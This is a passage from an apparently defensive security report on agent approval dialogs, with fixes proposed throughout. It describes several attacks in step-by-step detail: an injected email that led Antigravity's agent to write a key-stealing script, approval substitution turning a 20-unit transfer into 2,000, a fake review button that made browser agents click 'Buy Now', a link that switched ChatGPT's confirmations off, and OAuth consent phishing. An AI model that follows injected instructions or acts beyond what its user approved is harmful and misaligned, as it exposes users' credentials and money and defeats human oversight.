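The user had connected an inbox to the agent and asked it to check and handle recent emails. One email was disguised as a routine request for a company backup. The agent followed its instructions and wrote a script to collect private keys and certificates from the user's machine and send them to an outside server. Antigravity then asked for permission to run the script. The dialog showed the script's name and location and an option to always allow it, but not its commands, the files it would collect or the server that would receive them. The user approved, and the script sent the files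 to the server.

According to Padilla Soqui, if the agent had run the same steps as separate commands, Antigravity would have shown one dialog listing the key files and another marking the upload as unsafe and naming its destination. A screenshot shows a warning of this kind. Because the agent put both steps into a script, the user instead saw a single dialog with almost no information to judge them by.

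The article calls the script `gmail.py` in some places and `up.sh` in others, so the exact sequence is hard to reconstruct. It includes a screenshot of the dialog and clearly describes what the dialog left out. Its claim that the agent talked the user into approving the theft is less well supported. The agent's summary, which disclosed the script's real contents and the destination, appeared only after the upload. Before that, the user had a harmless-looking name and no explanation from the agent.

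Straiker reported the problem on 13 July. On 31 July, Google classified the report as a duplicate, which suggests that it already knew about the problem from someone else's report. Google acknowledged Straiker's report on 7 August, and Padilla Soqui mentions no fix. The agent had just written the script, so Antigravity could presumably have read the contents before asking for approval.

### What Wiz's three repairs would have stopped

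Wiz recommends that products resolve links before showing a dialog, warn the user when the real path is outside the workspace, and write to disk only after the user approves.

Resolving links first would have corrected the dialogs that Wiz saw in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, as well as the one in Claude Code's VS Code extension. It would have exposed SymJack only if the product also resolved the paths inside shell commands. Utevsky therefore recommends treating a shell copy or move as a write, subject to the same checks as the agent's own editing tools. In all these cases, the user would still have to recognise that the real path is a strange place for a project setting or a video.

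A warning about paths outside the workspace would help users who don't recognise the path. It would apply to Wiz's test repository, where the login file was in the developer's home folder, but not to most of the SymJack demonstrations, where the link led to a settings file inside the project. Such files need protection wherever they are, and Utevsky suggests that a project's own settings should not be able to authorise the programs an agent starts.

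Waiting for approval before writing would have stopped Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment from changing the login file before the user could object. It would also have closed the fallback in Cursor. But those users might still have seen only a dialog about `project_settings.json`, like the one that misled Claude Code users, so the dialog must also show the resolved path. The rule covers only writes, so reads need a permission check too. In another of Wiz's tests, Augment followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and displayed them in the chat without asking.

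None of the three measures would have stopped the theft in Straiker's test. The script's location was real, and Antigravity waited for the user's answer before running it. A fully resolved path would have shown the user the same name and location without revealing the upload.

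## Approvals applied to a different action from the one reviewed

A user can read a complete and accurate approval dialog, approve the action, and still trigger a different one, because several software components handle the action before it runs. One writes the text the user sees. Another stores the pending tool call, sometimes for hours if the approver is away. A third rebuilds the call after approval and sends it to the tool. Each component works from its own version of the action, and the approval protects the user only if those versions agree on everything that matters.

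*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) tested what happens in several agent products when the action a person reviews differs from the one that runs. Kumar, an independent security researcher, uses "Loopjacking" for a failure in which a person approves one action and the product uses that approval to run a materially different one. The term covers both representation mismatch, where the dialog is wrong, and post-approval substitution, where the action changes later. Some Lies-in-the-Loop attacks therefore count as Loopjacking too. Weng and others had already argued that the approved action must be the one that runs, and Kumar doesn't present this rule as new.

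### Six conditions for counting a case

A loose definition would take in almost any attack on an agent that asks for approval, so Kumar counts a case only if it meets six conditions:

1. A person, or a separate approving role, makes a decision that the product records.
2. The action that runs differs in a way that matters for authorisation, and not just in formatting.
3. An attacker can cause the difference through a route that the product supports or that is realistically within reach.
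4. The product's own code displays, stores, changes or uses the approval in a way that releases the other action.
5. The evidence includes the exact action that reached the tool. A statement from the model or a "pending" status is not enough.
6. The attacker could not have produced the same effect without the approval.

The sixth condition is the strictest. If attackers can run the harmful action directly, the product has a serious flaw, but the attackers gain nothing by hijacking an approval. The conditions also exclude the Kiro attack that Fishbein reported, because nobody approved rewriting the settings file, and cases where users knowingly approve a harmful action they can see in full.

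Kumar assumes an attacker with limited rights, such as an employee who can request a payment but not approve one, an outsider who can write to a repository, or another agent. The attacker doesn't need to control the model or win a race against the approver. Kumar excludes anyone who can rewrite all of a product's trusted approval records, since that person already controls what the product authorises.

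### How a 20-unit transfer became 2,000

Kumar chose four products because they handle approvals in different ways, so the results can't show how common the problem is. The tests used released software on isolated machines. Fixed scripts replaced the language models because the suspected fault was in the surrounding code. For the substitution tests, a mock payment tool recorded whatever it received in a ledger and moved no money.

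A script also gave the approvals, and only after checking that the product had displayed the expected action. The study therefore tests whether software carries out only the approved action, and provides no evidence about what people notice. One researcher ran all the tests, and nobody had independently repeated them when the paper came out, although Kumar published the evidence for others to check.

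The clearest case is Agno AgentOS, server software that runs agents and lets other programs control them over a network. Kumar set up one account, the "maker", that could start and continue its own runs but could not approve anything. An administrator could approve. The attack then went as follows:

1. The maker asked for a transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor. AgentOS paused and stored an approval request with the exact tool name and arguments.
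2. The administrator saw a transfer of 20 units to that vendor and approved it.
3. The maker told AgentOS to continue, and supplied a changed copy of the tool call with the original call identifier. The copy specified 2,000 units and a destination that the attacker had chosen.
4. AgentOS found no approval still outstanding, accepted the changed call and transferred 2,000 units.

The administrator was not careless. AgentOS could have caught the change, because its approval record still listed 20 units and the vendor, but its code matched the identifier without comparing the arguments with that record.

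The changed transfer ran in all five trials on each of seven releases, from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Unchanged transfers also ran, and AgentOS rejected the maker's attempts to make the larger transfer directly. Version 2.5.5 ran the changed transfer too, but Kumar excluded it because the maker could make that transfer without approval in that version. As of 10 September 2026, Kumar knew of no release that fixed the problem. An experimental check that compared the stored action with the current one blocked the changed transfer of 2,000 units and allowed the unchanged transfer of 20.

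### An edit between reading and answering

LangGraph Agent Server, another product for running agents, failed at a slightly different moment. The maker could edit a shared thread, which holds an agent's conversation and pending work, but could not resume it or make the transfer. After the approver opened the thread and saw the 20-unit transfer, but before they answered, the maker replaced the pending call with one for 2,000 units under the same identifier.

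The approver then said yes to the transfer they had reviewed, but it had already been replaced. The server resumed from the current contents of the thread and paid out 2,000 units using the approver's permissions. The swap came after the review but before the answer. Kumar still classes it as post-approval substitution, which makes sense because the approver had decided based on an accurate view.

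Kumar reproduced this on 12 versions, from 0.7.5 to 0.14.0, but always with a custom permission policy that let the maker edit the pending action. LangGraph supports such policies, and a team that shares threads might write one, but Kumar doesn't claim it is the default. When the policy refused the maker's edit, approval released the original 20 units. This makes the result weaker evidence against LangGraph than the AgentOS result is against Agno. Kumar also ran the tests on a version of the server that keeps its data in memory, and could not test the production set-up with a Postgres database because it required a licence key.

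### Why an identifier or an "approved" flag fails

Software gives each tool call an identifier so that it can match the call with its result. The identifier contains no information about the amount or the destination. In both transfer attacks, the identifier stayed the same while the arguments changed.

A flag that marks a whole run as approved is weaker still. It records only that someone approved something during the run, so any later call in the run can use that approval. AgentOS made roughly this mistake when it treated having no outstanding approval as permission for whatever the maker sent next.

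The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, rejected altered calls in Kumar's tests. It also pauses a run for approval, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an application receives a state from which it can resume the same run. Kumar saved a call awaiting approval, changed its arguments in the saved copy but kept the identifier, and resumed the run. In all three trials on each of versions 0.22.0 and 0.22.2, the toolkit raised an error and nothing reached the ledger. Unchanged calls ran normally.

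The difference is that the toolkit records the approved call's contents and checks the call against that record when the task resumes. Saving a task for later is therefore safe if this check still happens on resuming. Kumar tested ordinary approvals of single calls, so the result doesn't cover standing "always approve" permissions or an attacker who can alter both the call and its approval record.

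The same problem can arise between agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has a status for tasks awaiting authorisation. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity tools for agents, the protocol's draft now includes a warning that this status does not itself authorise any operation. Agents also cannot assume that a credential obtained while a task has this status covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol provides for it. Kumar found that the older text was unclear about these responsibilities, but does not consider this a vulnerability in A2A itself.

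AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field naming the operation. The receiving agent has to infer it from free text, so a product has nothing exact to compare with what the user approved. A developer who wants to bind an approval to an action must first add a structured description of the action.

### OpenClaw's shortened commands

The representation mismatch in Kumar's study occurred in OpenClaw, which can send an approved command to another machine to run. Some commands start a shell and give it a short instruction, followed by arguments for that instruction. In version 2026.2.23, the approval text included the instruction but left out the arguments, while the other machine ran the whole command.

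In Kumar's three trials on that version, the missing arguments created a harmless marker file that the approver could not have anticipated. Version 2026.2.24 refused the mismatched command in all three trials and still ran an ordinary approved one. According to OpenClaw's advisory, *OpenClaw's system.run shell-wrapper positional argv carriers could execute hidden commands* (GitHub, 2026), the repair takes the displayed text from the full command in these cases and rejects a shortened version that doesn't match what will run. This is the only failure in the study for which Kumar could test both a faulty release and the vendor's repair.

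OpenClaw versions up to 2026.3.8 could still show the approver a familiar command while running it through a different, outer program, according to GitHub's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026). An attacker who could place that outer program on the machine could get it to run under a misleading approval. Since 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the exact outer command and shown the inner one only as a secondary preview.

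The public records make it hard to tell when the February flaw was fixed. GitLab's *Shell wrapper argv could change between approval and execution* (2026) contains a July advisory for what looks like the same flaw, and NVD's *CVE-2026-53822* lists every version before 2026.5.18 as affected. Kumar found that the May releases already contained the February fix and treats the later advisory as a duplicate. This reading of the code is reasonable, but neither OpenClaw nor GitHub has formally merged the records.

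### An approved Cursor setting that could change later

The substitution can also come months after the approval. Cursor, an AI code editor, lets a project include a settings file that lists external MCP tools and the commands that start them. The user approves each entry once. In versions 1.2.4 and below, an attacker could later replace an approved entry's harmless command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without a warning or a new prompt. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) reproduces Cursor's advisory, the source of these details.

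The attacker needed permission to change the shared repository's active branches, or a way to write files on the user's machine. That rules out most strangers, but not a malicious colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. The user had approved an accurate description of a harmless command, perhaps long before the attack.

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) named the flaw "MCPoison" and traced it to Cursor tying the approval to the entry's name without checking whether the command or its arguments had changed. AgentOS later relied on a call identifier in much the same way. In Cursor, a replacement command or arguments could run each time the user opened the project. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In their tests of that version, any change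 to an entry, even an added space, brought up a new prompt.

A one-space difference between two commands can justify asking for approval again, because it can change which program runs. OpenClaw once identified approvals by their displayed text, with some spaces trimmed, but ran the untrimmed command. The program that ran could therefore differ from the one the approver saw, according to GitLab's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026).

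Kumar's rule is more lenient than Cursor's and requires a new approval only after a material change. This spares users some unnecessary dialogs, but the product must classify each change, and if it misclassifies a material one, the altered action runs without a new approval. A safer way to reduce the dialogs is to convert every action into one standard form before displaying it. This removes harmless differences in layout, so the later comparison can be exact.

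### What the approval record must contain

To bind an approval to an action, the product first creates a record when it shows the dialog. Kumar recommends including more than the command in this record, and another OpenClaw flaw shows why. In some set-ups, someone with access to an earlier approval's identifier could reuse it with different environment variables. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026), version 2026.2.26 fixed this by checking the command, the folder, the agent and session, and a fingerprint of the environment variables. If any of these is missing or different, OpenClaw refuses to run the command.

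The table applies Kumar's list to the 20-unit transfer.

| What the record contains | In the transfer | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, every material argument, the target and the kind of effect | A payment of 20 units to the approved vendor | Someone changes the amount or the destination |
| Any surroundings that can change the effect, such as the folder or environment variables | The payment system that will receive the request | The same command does something else |
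| The requester, and the task or session | The maker and this run | An approval from one task releases an action in another |
| The approver, and the policy that applied | The administrator, under the payment rules | Nobody can verify that the approver had the authority |
| A number used only once, the creation and expiry times, and whether the approval is still unused | One payment, valid for a short time | The vendor receives the 20 units twice |
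| A digest of the full description that the approver saw | A short code calculated from the details above | The screen and the record disagree unnoticed |

A digest is a short code calculated from the description of an action. Changing 20 to 2,000 produces a different code, so the product can detect the change without comparing the two descriptions word by word. This helps only if the product calculates the digest from the complete action. A digest of OpenClaw's shortened text would have matched without protecting users.

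### What to compare just before the action runs

The second half of the repair takes place at the last point where the product can still stop the action. Kumar's procedure has five steps:

1. Find the approval, and refuse the action if the approval is missing, expired, withdrawn or already used, or belongs to another person or task.
2. Rebuild the complete action that is about to run and compare it with the record. If anything material differs, refuse it or ask for a new approval.
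3. Check the action against the current rules, since an administrator may have blocked the destination after the approval.
4. Mark the approval as used in the same operation that releases the action, so that a retry cannot release it again.
5. Log the approved action, the action that ran, the decision and the result.

For the changed AgentOS transfer, the second step would have found the wrong amount and the wrong destination.

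The comparison has to come after the product has made all its changes to the command, such as filling in defaults and expanding abbreviations. OpenClaw 2026.3.1 got this wrong. A new step meant to make approvals safer rewrote some commands without updating the approval text, and the rewritten command could run a script from the working folder instead of the command shown on the screen. GitHub's *OpenClaw's Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift* (2026) lists 2026.3.2 as the fixed version.

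A product can also store the complete action when it asks for approval and later run that stored copy. The OpenClaw agent's *Exec approvals* documentation describes this arrangement for commands sent to another machine. If the requester changes the command, folder, agent or session in the meantime, OpenClaw rejects the run as a mismatch.

OpenClaw also tries to tie an approval to the contents of a script. It refuses to run a script that has changed since the approval, and won't create the approval if it can't identify exactly one file to check. The documentation calls this a best effort, because a program can load other files in ways that OpenClaw doesn't track. The check would not have helped the Antigravity user in Straiker's test, because the dialog never showed the script's contents and so the script did not need to change after the approval.

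Restricting who can edit a pending action, as the safer LangGraph policy did, adds useful protection. Kumar does not consider it a substitute for the comparison, because people and programs sometimes have good reasons to update a waiting task. With binding, they can still update it, and the approver gets a new dialog for the new action.

Kumar advises developers to test a product by changing one material detail of an action through every route that remains open after the review, then inspecting what the tool received. A success message or an "approved" status won't reveal a substitution. The tests should also confirm that unchanged actions still run, that refused actions have no effect, and that expired or used approvals no longer work.

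## Confirmations in browser agents

Binding protects a user who knows what the approved action will do. The text of a shell command or payment request usually gives a good idea of this. A browser agent clicks, types and opens pages on websites, and its steps often reveal much less. A tool call may contain only an instruction to click element 7 on the current page. Even if the product records that click, checks that nothing has changed and carries it out exactly, the user may not know whether element 7 opens more reviews or places an order.

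A browser agent relies on the page to interpret what a click will do. The website's owner writes the button labels, item names and prices, and sellers, reviewers and other visitors may also write parts of the page. A coding agent's dialog can contain an outsider's false description too, but the shell runs the command shown beside it by fixed rules, whereas a click's effect depends on the website's server, which neither the agent nor the browser can inspect.

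### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ask about

Browser products usually call the approval dialog a confirmation. The product details below come from OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

| Product | What the user confirms | What the agent refuses or leaves to the user |
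|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (cloud browser and desktop app) | Access to a new website, by default; purchases, bookings, messages, deletions, changes to account permissions, sharing of personal information | Typing passwords |
| Claude in Chrome | In manual mode, a plan that lists the websites; in every mode, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations | Purchases, financial trades, new accounts, permanent deletions |
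| Gemini in Chrome | Starting a task, sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, signing in with a saved password | Final payment, terms of service and new accounts, which the agent may ask the user to handle |

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer. When a site requires a login, the user can check the site's address and a preview of the sign-in form, and a second model looks for signs of phishing. The password then goes to the remote browser without passing through the model. In the desktop app, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will send, where and why. It asks for confirmation immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

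Watch Mode, an older OpenAI safeguard, was part of ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. On sensitive sites, it paused the agent if the user left the agent's tab, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025). OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the last day of its Atlas browser, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's undated advice page, *Understanding prompt injections*, still lists Watch Mode and an Atlas feature among the company's protections.

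Watch Mode kept the real page in front of the user. The cloud browser can continue after the user closes their computer, and it requests confirmation in the chat. A user who returns to that message may not have seen the page, so the message's accuracy matters more than it did under Watch Mode.

A confirmation also has to appear at the right moment. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes fixed checks and checks that depend on a model's judgment. Chrome compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before its password manager signs in. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because a model first has to recognise the step as a purchase or a message. If it mistakes a purchase button for a harmless one, the confirmation may never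 appear.

Claude in Chrome also lets users turn off most confirmations. It has an automatic mode, in which Claude reviews each action and blocks those it considers unsafe, and a mode that skips both approvals and automatic checks. Anthropic says some actions, including granting authorisations, still need explicit permission in every mode. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users can turn off requests for access to new websites, but they still have to confirm important actions such as payments. Google warns that users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

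### One purchase confirmation, field by field

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy a steel kettle for under $40. The agent finds one on a marketplace where anyone can open a shop, fills in the order and shows the user an unusually complete confirmation request.

| Field | What the user sees | Where the value comes from | Verified or repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The marketplace's address | The browser's own connection | Verified, though a genuine address doesn't make the seller honest |
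| Seller | "Kitchen Direct" | The seller's profile | Repeated |
| Item | "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres" | The seller's listing | Repeated |
| Quantity | 1 | A box on the order form | Partly verified. The browser can read the box, but "1" might mean one pack of ten |
| Total | $34.99 | The page | Repeated. The website's server determines the charge |
| Delivery address | The user's home | The user's account on the website, or text the agent typed | Verified only if the browser has a saved address to compare and can read the one in the order |
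| Card | The last four digits | The page, or the browser's saved cards | Verified only if the browser filled in the card itself |
| Button | "Place order" | The page's code | Partly verified. The browser can identify the exact button and read its label, but can't see what the server will do |
| Reason | "You asked for a kettle under $40" | The model | Repeated. The product could show the user's original request beside it |

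Shoppers care most about the seller, item and price, and the browser can only repeat these details. It could still check that the confirmation matches the page. That would catch an agent that read $34.99 and reported $24.99, or one that took the price from a review. The check wouldn't catch a seller who lists a toy kettle as a real one, but shoppers also face that risk without an agent.

The verifiable fields help only if the product fills them in from the browser's own records. If the model writes the whole confirmation as a chat message, even the website's address is unverified text from the model. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't specify whether the model or fixed code writes the confirmations.

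Google's approach to payment avoids part of this problem. When Gemini hands over the final step, the user sees the website's own checkout page and presses the real button. The page may still be deceptive, but the user does not have to rely on a summary of it.

In principle, a hostile seller could fill several of these fields with false values, but the main disclosed attacks on browser agents have worked differently. In the closest case, the attacker changed which button the agent was about to press and left the wording of the confirmation unchanged.

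### False data that leaves the user's task intact

In ordinary prompt injection, the agent mistakes an outsider's text for instructions and so drops or extends the user's task. In the attacks that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, the agent continues with the user's task but accepts an outsider's text as reliable information from its own tools.

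They divide what the model reads into instructions (*I*), trusted data that the product or its tools generate (*T*), and untrusted data that outsiders can write (*U*). In an email, the sender field belongs to *T* and the body to *U*. The attacker adds some text, *X*, to the untrusted part. The attack succeeds if the model responds almost as it would if *X* had been in the trusted part:

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *X*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *X*, *U*)

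This can happen because the model receives both kinds of data in one stream of text, separated by punctuation or line breaks. The model infers where the boundaries are, whereas an ordinary program finds them by exact rules, so text that merely resembles a boundary may mislead the model.

The researchers' main test on browser agents used a shopping site with a hostile product review:

1. The user asked the agent to summarise the reviews on the page.
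2. The agent's page-reading tool made a simplified list of the page's contents for the model and gave every element a number. The tool also kept a private map from each number to the real element.
3. The hostile review contained text that looked like another entry in this list, a button for reading more. It carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button.
4. The model wanted the rest of the reviews and chose the false button.
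5. The agent looked up the number in its map and clicked "Buy Now".

Based on the information the model had, the click served the user's request, so a defence that looks for a change of goal would have little basis for flagging it.

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser (an open-source browser agent) and the browser in Google's Antigravity. For Antigravity, the researchers falsified a button's position on the screen. The attack failed on Atlas, which gave elements random identifiers that the reviewer could not predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared.

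A separate benchmark measured how often models alone accept such a false button, using 45 cases with synthetic pages in Nanobrowser's format. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, 93.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest rate was 33.3%, for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models date from 2025 and the test set is small, so the ranking is poor evidence about current products, but the weakness clearly wasn't limited to one developer.

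Random identifiers reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all six models, but it returned to between 60% and 100% when the attacker guessed the identifier correctly. Removing suspicious punctuation from page text also helped, but the models' accuracy on harmless pages fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%, because ordinary text needs punctuation. Random identifiers are the better defense for browser agents, although they protect only the link between a number and a button, not the price or the item's name.

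### A confirmation that didn't name the button

None of these tests had human participants. However, one of the attacked products, Claude in Chrome, did show a confirmation before the click. The message began "Claude wants to click on" and named the website, but it didn't identify the button or give a reason.

Choi and colleagues conclude that users could not tell the harmful click from a legitimate one. They didn't measure how many people would approve it, but the conclusion follows from the dialog, which gave the same information for any click on that website. A user could avoid the purchase only by suspecting every click or by inspecting the page independently.

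This is a representation mismatch by omission. The dialog already left out the button's real label, so the attacker didn't have to alter the message. The fix is simple because the agent's private map linked the number to the real button. If the dialog had used that map to print the label, a user waiting for a summary of reviews would have seen a request to click "Buy Now".

Anthropic's permissions guide now prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode. A prohibition that depends on the model's understanding of its action would not reliably stop this attack, because the model interpreted the click as opening more reviews. The prohibition would also need to apply to the button actually clicked.

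Claude in Chrome's message gave too little information to expose the attack, but adding a reason written by the model would not help much. In another of the researchers' tests, Claude Code, a coding agent, read a GitHub issue comment written to look as if it came from the project's maintainer. This time the attacker's text did alter the approval dialog. The dialog showed the real installation command, but its description attributed the suggestion to the maintainer, which gave the user a false reason to trust the command.

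A warning from a second model can also mislead the user. The researchers tested AlignmentCheck, a tool that judges whether an agent's action fits the user's request, on 108 data-injection attacks in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. It allowed 94 of the attacks and sent 14 for human review. Its explanation identified the false data in only one of those 14. A reviewer who investigated the stated reason in the other 13 might have found nothing wrong and approved the action.

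Parker explains that Chrome's own checking model receives only a description of the proposed action, without unfiltered page content, so a web page can't influence it directly. Choi and colleagues didn't test this model. Whether it would catch the false button probably depends on whether the description includes the real button's label or only the main model's account of it.

In the same simulated tasks, a system called CaMeL tracked where each piece of data came from and restricted how the agent could use it. With the strictest version, every data-injection attack failed, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL.

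### A link that switched confirmations off

An attacker who can disable confirmations does not need to falsify them. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger* describes a flaw that allows this in ChatGPT's builder for Workspace Agents. The builder creates an agent from a written description, connects it to services such as Outlook and Slack, and can run it on a schedule.

In the demonstration, the user received an email with a link to the genuine ChatGPT website. Clicking the link opened the builder, which immediately carried out instructions contained in the link as if the user had typed and sent them. The user may have been able to watch the builder work, but there was no confirmation dialog.

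The builder created an agent and attached services that the user had already connected to ChatGPT. By default, the agent would have asked before sending an email, but the instructions in the link changed this setting for Outlook to "Never ask". The builder then published the agent and ran it in preview mode, which acted on the user's real accounts. The builder also scheduled the agent to check the inbox every five minutes for further orders from the attacker.

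The attack required a user who was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. The user had approved ChatGPT's use of that service, and the builder extended this permission to a new agent that the user had not requested or reviewed. Even the permission page for connected apps did not appear, because the connection already existed.

OpenAI's builder should have asked the user before acting on instructions from a link, and it should not have let those instructions weaken the approval settings. In Kiro, an agent could similarly rewrite the settings that limited it.

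Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and that there was no sign of abuse. That closes this route, but written instructions that reach the builder another way might still make it turn off approvals. A separate confirmation for that change, written by fixed code, would protect users while still letting them choose fewer interruptions.

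### A fake alert inside ChatGPT's reply

Attackers can also put a false message in the window where users expect genuine ones. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes such an attack on ChatGPT's page summaries.

In a demonstration by Permiso, a user opened a web page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. The page contained instructions for the model, and the reply gave a real summary followed by what looked like an account alert about a new device, with a link chosen by the attacker. Permiso also got ChatGPT to display a QR code, which could send the user's phone to a dangerous address without showing it on the computer. Loading the image also gave the attacker's server the user's IP address and the time the reply appeared.

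The flaw was in ChatGPT, not Firefox, because ChatGPT displayed links and images from the web page as part of its own answer without labelling their source. A label would have shown the user that the alert came from the page. Blocking the automatic loading of outside images would have stopped the QR code and the tracking.

OpenAI first told Permiso that it could not reproduce the problem. It classified a revised report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso doesn't mention a fix in its account.

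ChatGPhish was a phishing attack, and the harm depended on what the user did with the link or QR code. No agent action was waiting for approval, so the attack didn't alter a confirmation. But ChatGPT's cloud browser also asks for confirmations in the chat. If an attacker can make a false account alert look like part of ChatGPT's answer, a false question about a booking might look just as convincing. The user's "yes" could then become part of the conversation that the agent reads before its next step.

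Permiso didn't test this. OpenAI has a rule against one version of it in the desktop app, where instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. It is harder to handle cases where the user really does answer, but the website wrote the question. To distinguish that answer from a reply to its own question, the product needs to record what it asked and which action the question concerned, and to accept the answer only through a control that page text cannot imitate.

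## OAuth consent phishing as a precedent

A permission page on Google's or Microsoft's own website is hard to imitate with outside text because the company's software draws the page and the browser shows the company's real address above it. Attackers have still been getting people to approve harmful requests on such pages since at least 2017.

### How a yes becomes a token

OAuth is a standard that lets an app use someone's account on another service without learning the password. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a county fair app that emails visitors' plans to their friends. The app sends the visitor to an identity provider, the company that manages their login. After the visitor signs in, the provider shows a permission page asking whether the app may see their contacts and send email for them.

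If the user accepts, the provider issues an authorisation code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The token gives the app access only to the parts of the account that the user agreed to share, and the app can use it without the password until the user or an administrator withdraws the permission. As Paubox points out, changing the password or ending the user's login sessions doesn't withdraw the permission, because it is separate from the login.

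Consent phishing tricks a user into granting a malicious app this access through a genuine permission page. It usually goes as follows:

1. The attacker registers an app with the provider, often under a name that resembles a well-known product.
2. The user receives an email or invitation that gives a reason to click a link.
3. The link leads to the provider's real permission page, which shows the app's name and the access it wants.
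4. The user accepts, and the attacker's app obtains a token.
5. The app copies mail, files or contacts, even after the user has signed out.

The usual defenses against phishing don't help against consent phishing. A user who checks the web address finds the correct one. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, confirms that the right person is signing in, but that person then gives the attacker's app access. hi120ki's blog post *Weaponize the MCP* makes the same point about passkeys, which protect against fake login pages because they work only on the real site, but here the user is on the real site. OAuth also checks that the app finishing a request is the one that started it, but in consent phishing the attacker's app does both.

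### Who writes the permission page

Like an agent's approval dialog, the permission page combines text from several sources.

| What the user sees | Who supplies it | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| The email or invitation before the page | The attacker | Nothing reliable |
| The page's web address | The provider | The page is genuine, but the app may not be |
| The app's name and logo | Whoever registered the app | Only as much as the provider has checked |
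| A "verified" badge, if there is one | The provider | Who published the app, if the provider's check worked |
| The list of permissions | The app's developer chooses them, and the provider words them | What the app could do, but not what it will do |

The provider's wording for a permission can be blunt. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* quotes Microsoft's description of one permission, "Have full access of your contacts". An attacker can request less access but can't soften this wording.

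The deception therefore lies in the app's identity and the story around it. In the notation adapted from Weng, the user's view *R* correctly shows what access the app will get but misstates who will get it, which is also a representation mismatch. Microsoft (2020) advised users to check that they recognised an app's name before agreeing. This helps against an unfamiliar name but not against a good copy of a familiar one. In one case that Wiz investigated, the fake name differed from the real one only by a zero in place of the letter O, according to Expert Insights' *Malicious OAuth Apps Target Microsoft Entra ID Users In Phishing Campaign* (2026).

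### The fake Google Docs app of May 2017

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails that appeared to come from someone they knew and to share a Google document. The link led to an app, falsely named "Google Docs", that requested access to the user's account. When a user agreed, the app sent the same email to that person's contacts.

Google's *Protecting you against phishing* reports that the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of users and that Google ended it within an hour. In its notice to business administrators, Google counts that hour from when it became aware of the problem. Its investigation found that the app retrieved contacts but did not expose the contents of emails or documents. Tom's Hardware converted 0.1% into a million people, which is best read as an upper limit. Google's figure doesn't include people who reached the permission page and refused, so it can't be used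 to measure how persuasive the page was.

The permission page did not verify the app's claim to be Google Docs. Google disabled the app and the accounts behind it, and revoked every permission users had granted it.

### Checks on apps and publishers

Eight days later, Agarwal (2017) announced in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* that Google would look harder for misleading app names during registration. Google would also review some new web apps by hand before they could ask the public for data, and it hoped to finish these reviews within three to seven business days. Until the review was complete, users would see an error message instead of the permission page.

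In July 2017, Google replaced the error message with an "unverified app" warning that users could click past (Google, 2017). This made testing easier for developers, but it also returned the decision to the user. Today, according to Google, an app that shows this warning can gain only 100 new users in total. The cap would severely limit a mass mailing like the one in 2017, but it offers little protection to a few carefully chosen victims.

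Microsoft introduced publisher verification, in which it checks the identity of the organisation behind an app and then adds a blue badge to the permission page. By July 2020, it had verified more than 660 apps from 390 publishers. That October, *Publisher verification and app consent policies are now generally available* (Simons, 2020) announced the full launch and changes to what users could approve from unverified publishers.

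Attackers then obtained the badge by fraud. In December 2022, Microsoft learned that they had impersonated real companies to join its partner programme and used those accounts to get malicious apps verified. Users at organisations mainly in the UK and Ireland approved the apps, which copied their email. Microsoft disabled the apps and tightened its vetting of partners (Microsoft, 2023). Users who had learned to look for the badge were probably worse off in this case than those who had never heard of it.

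### Review of sensitive permissions

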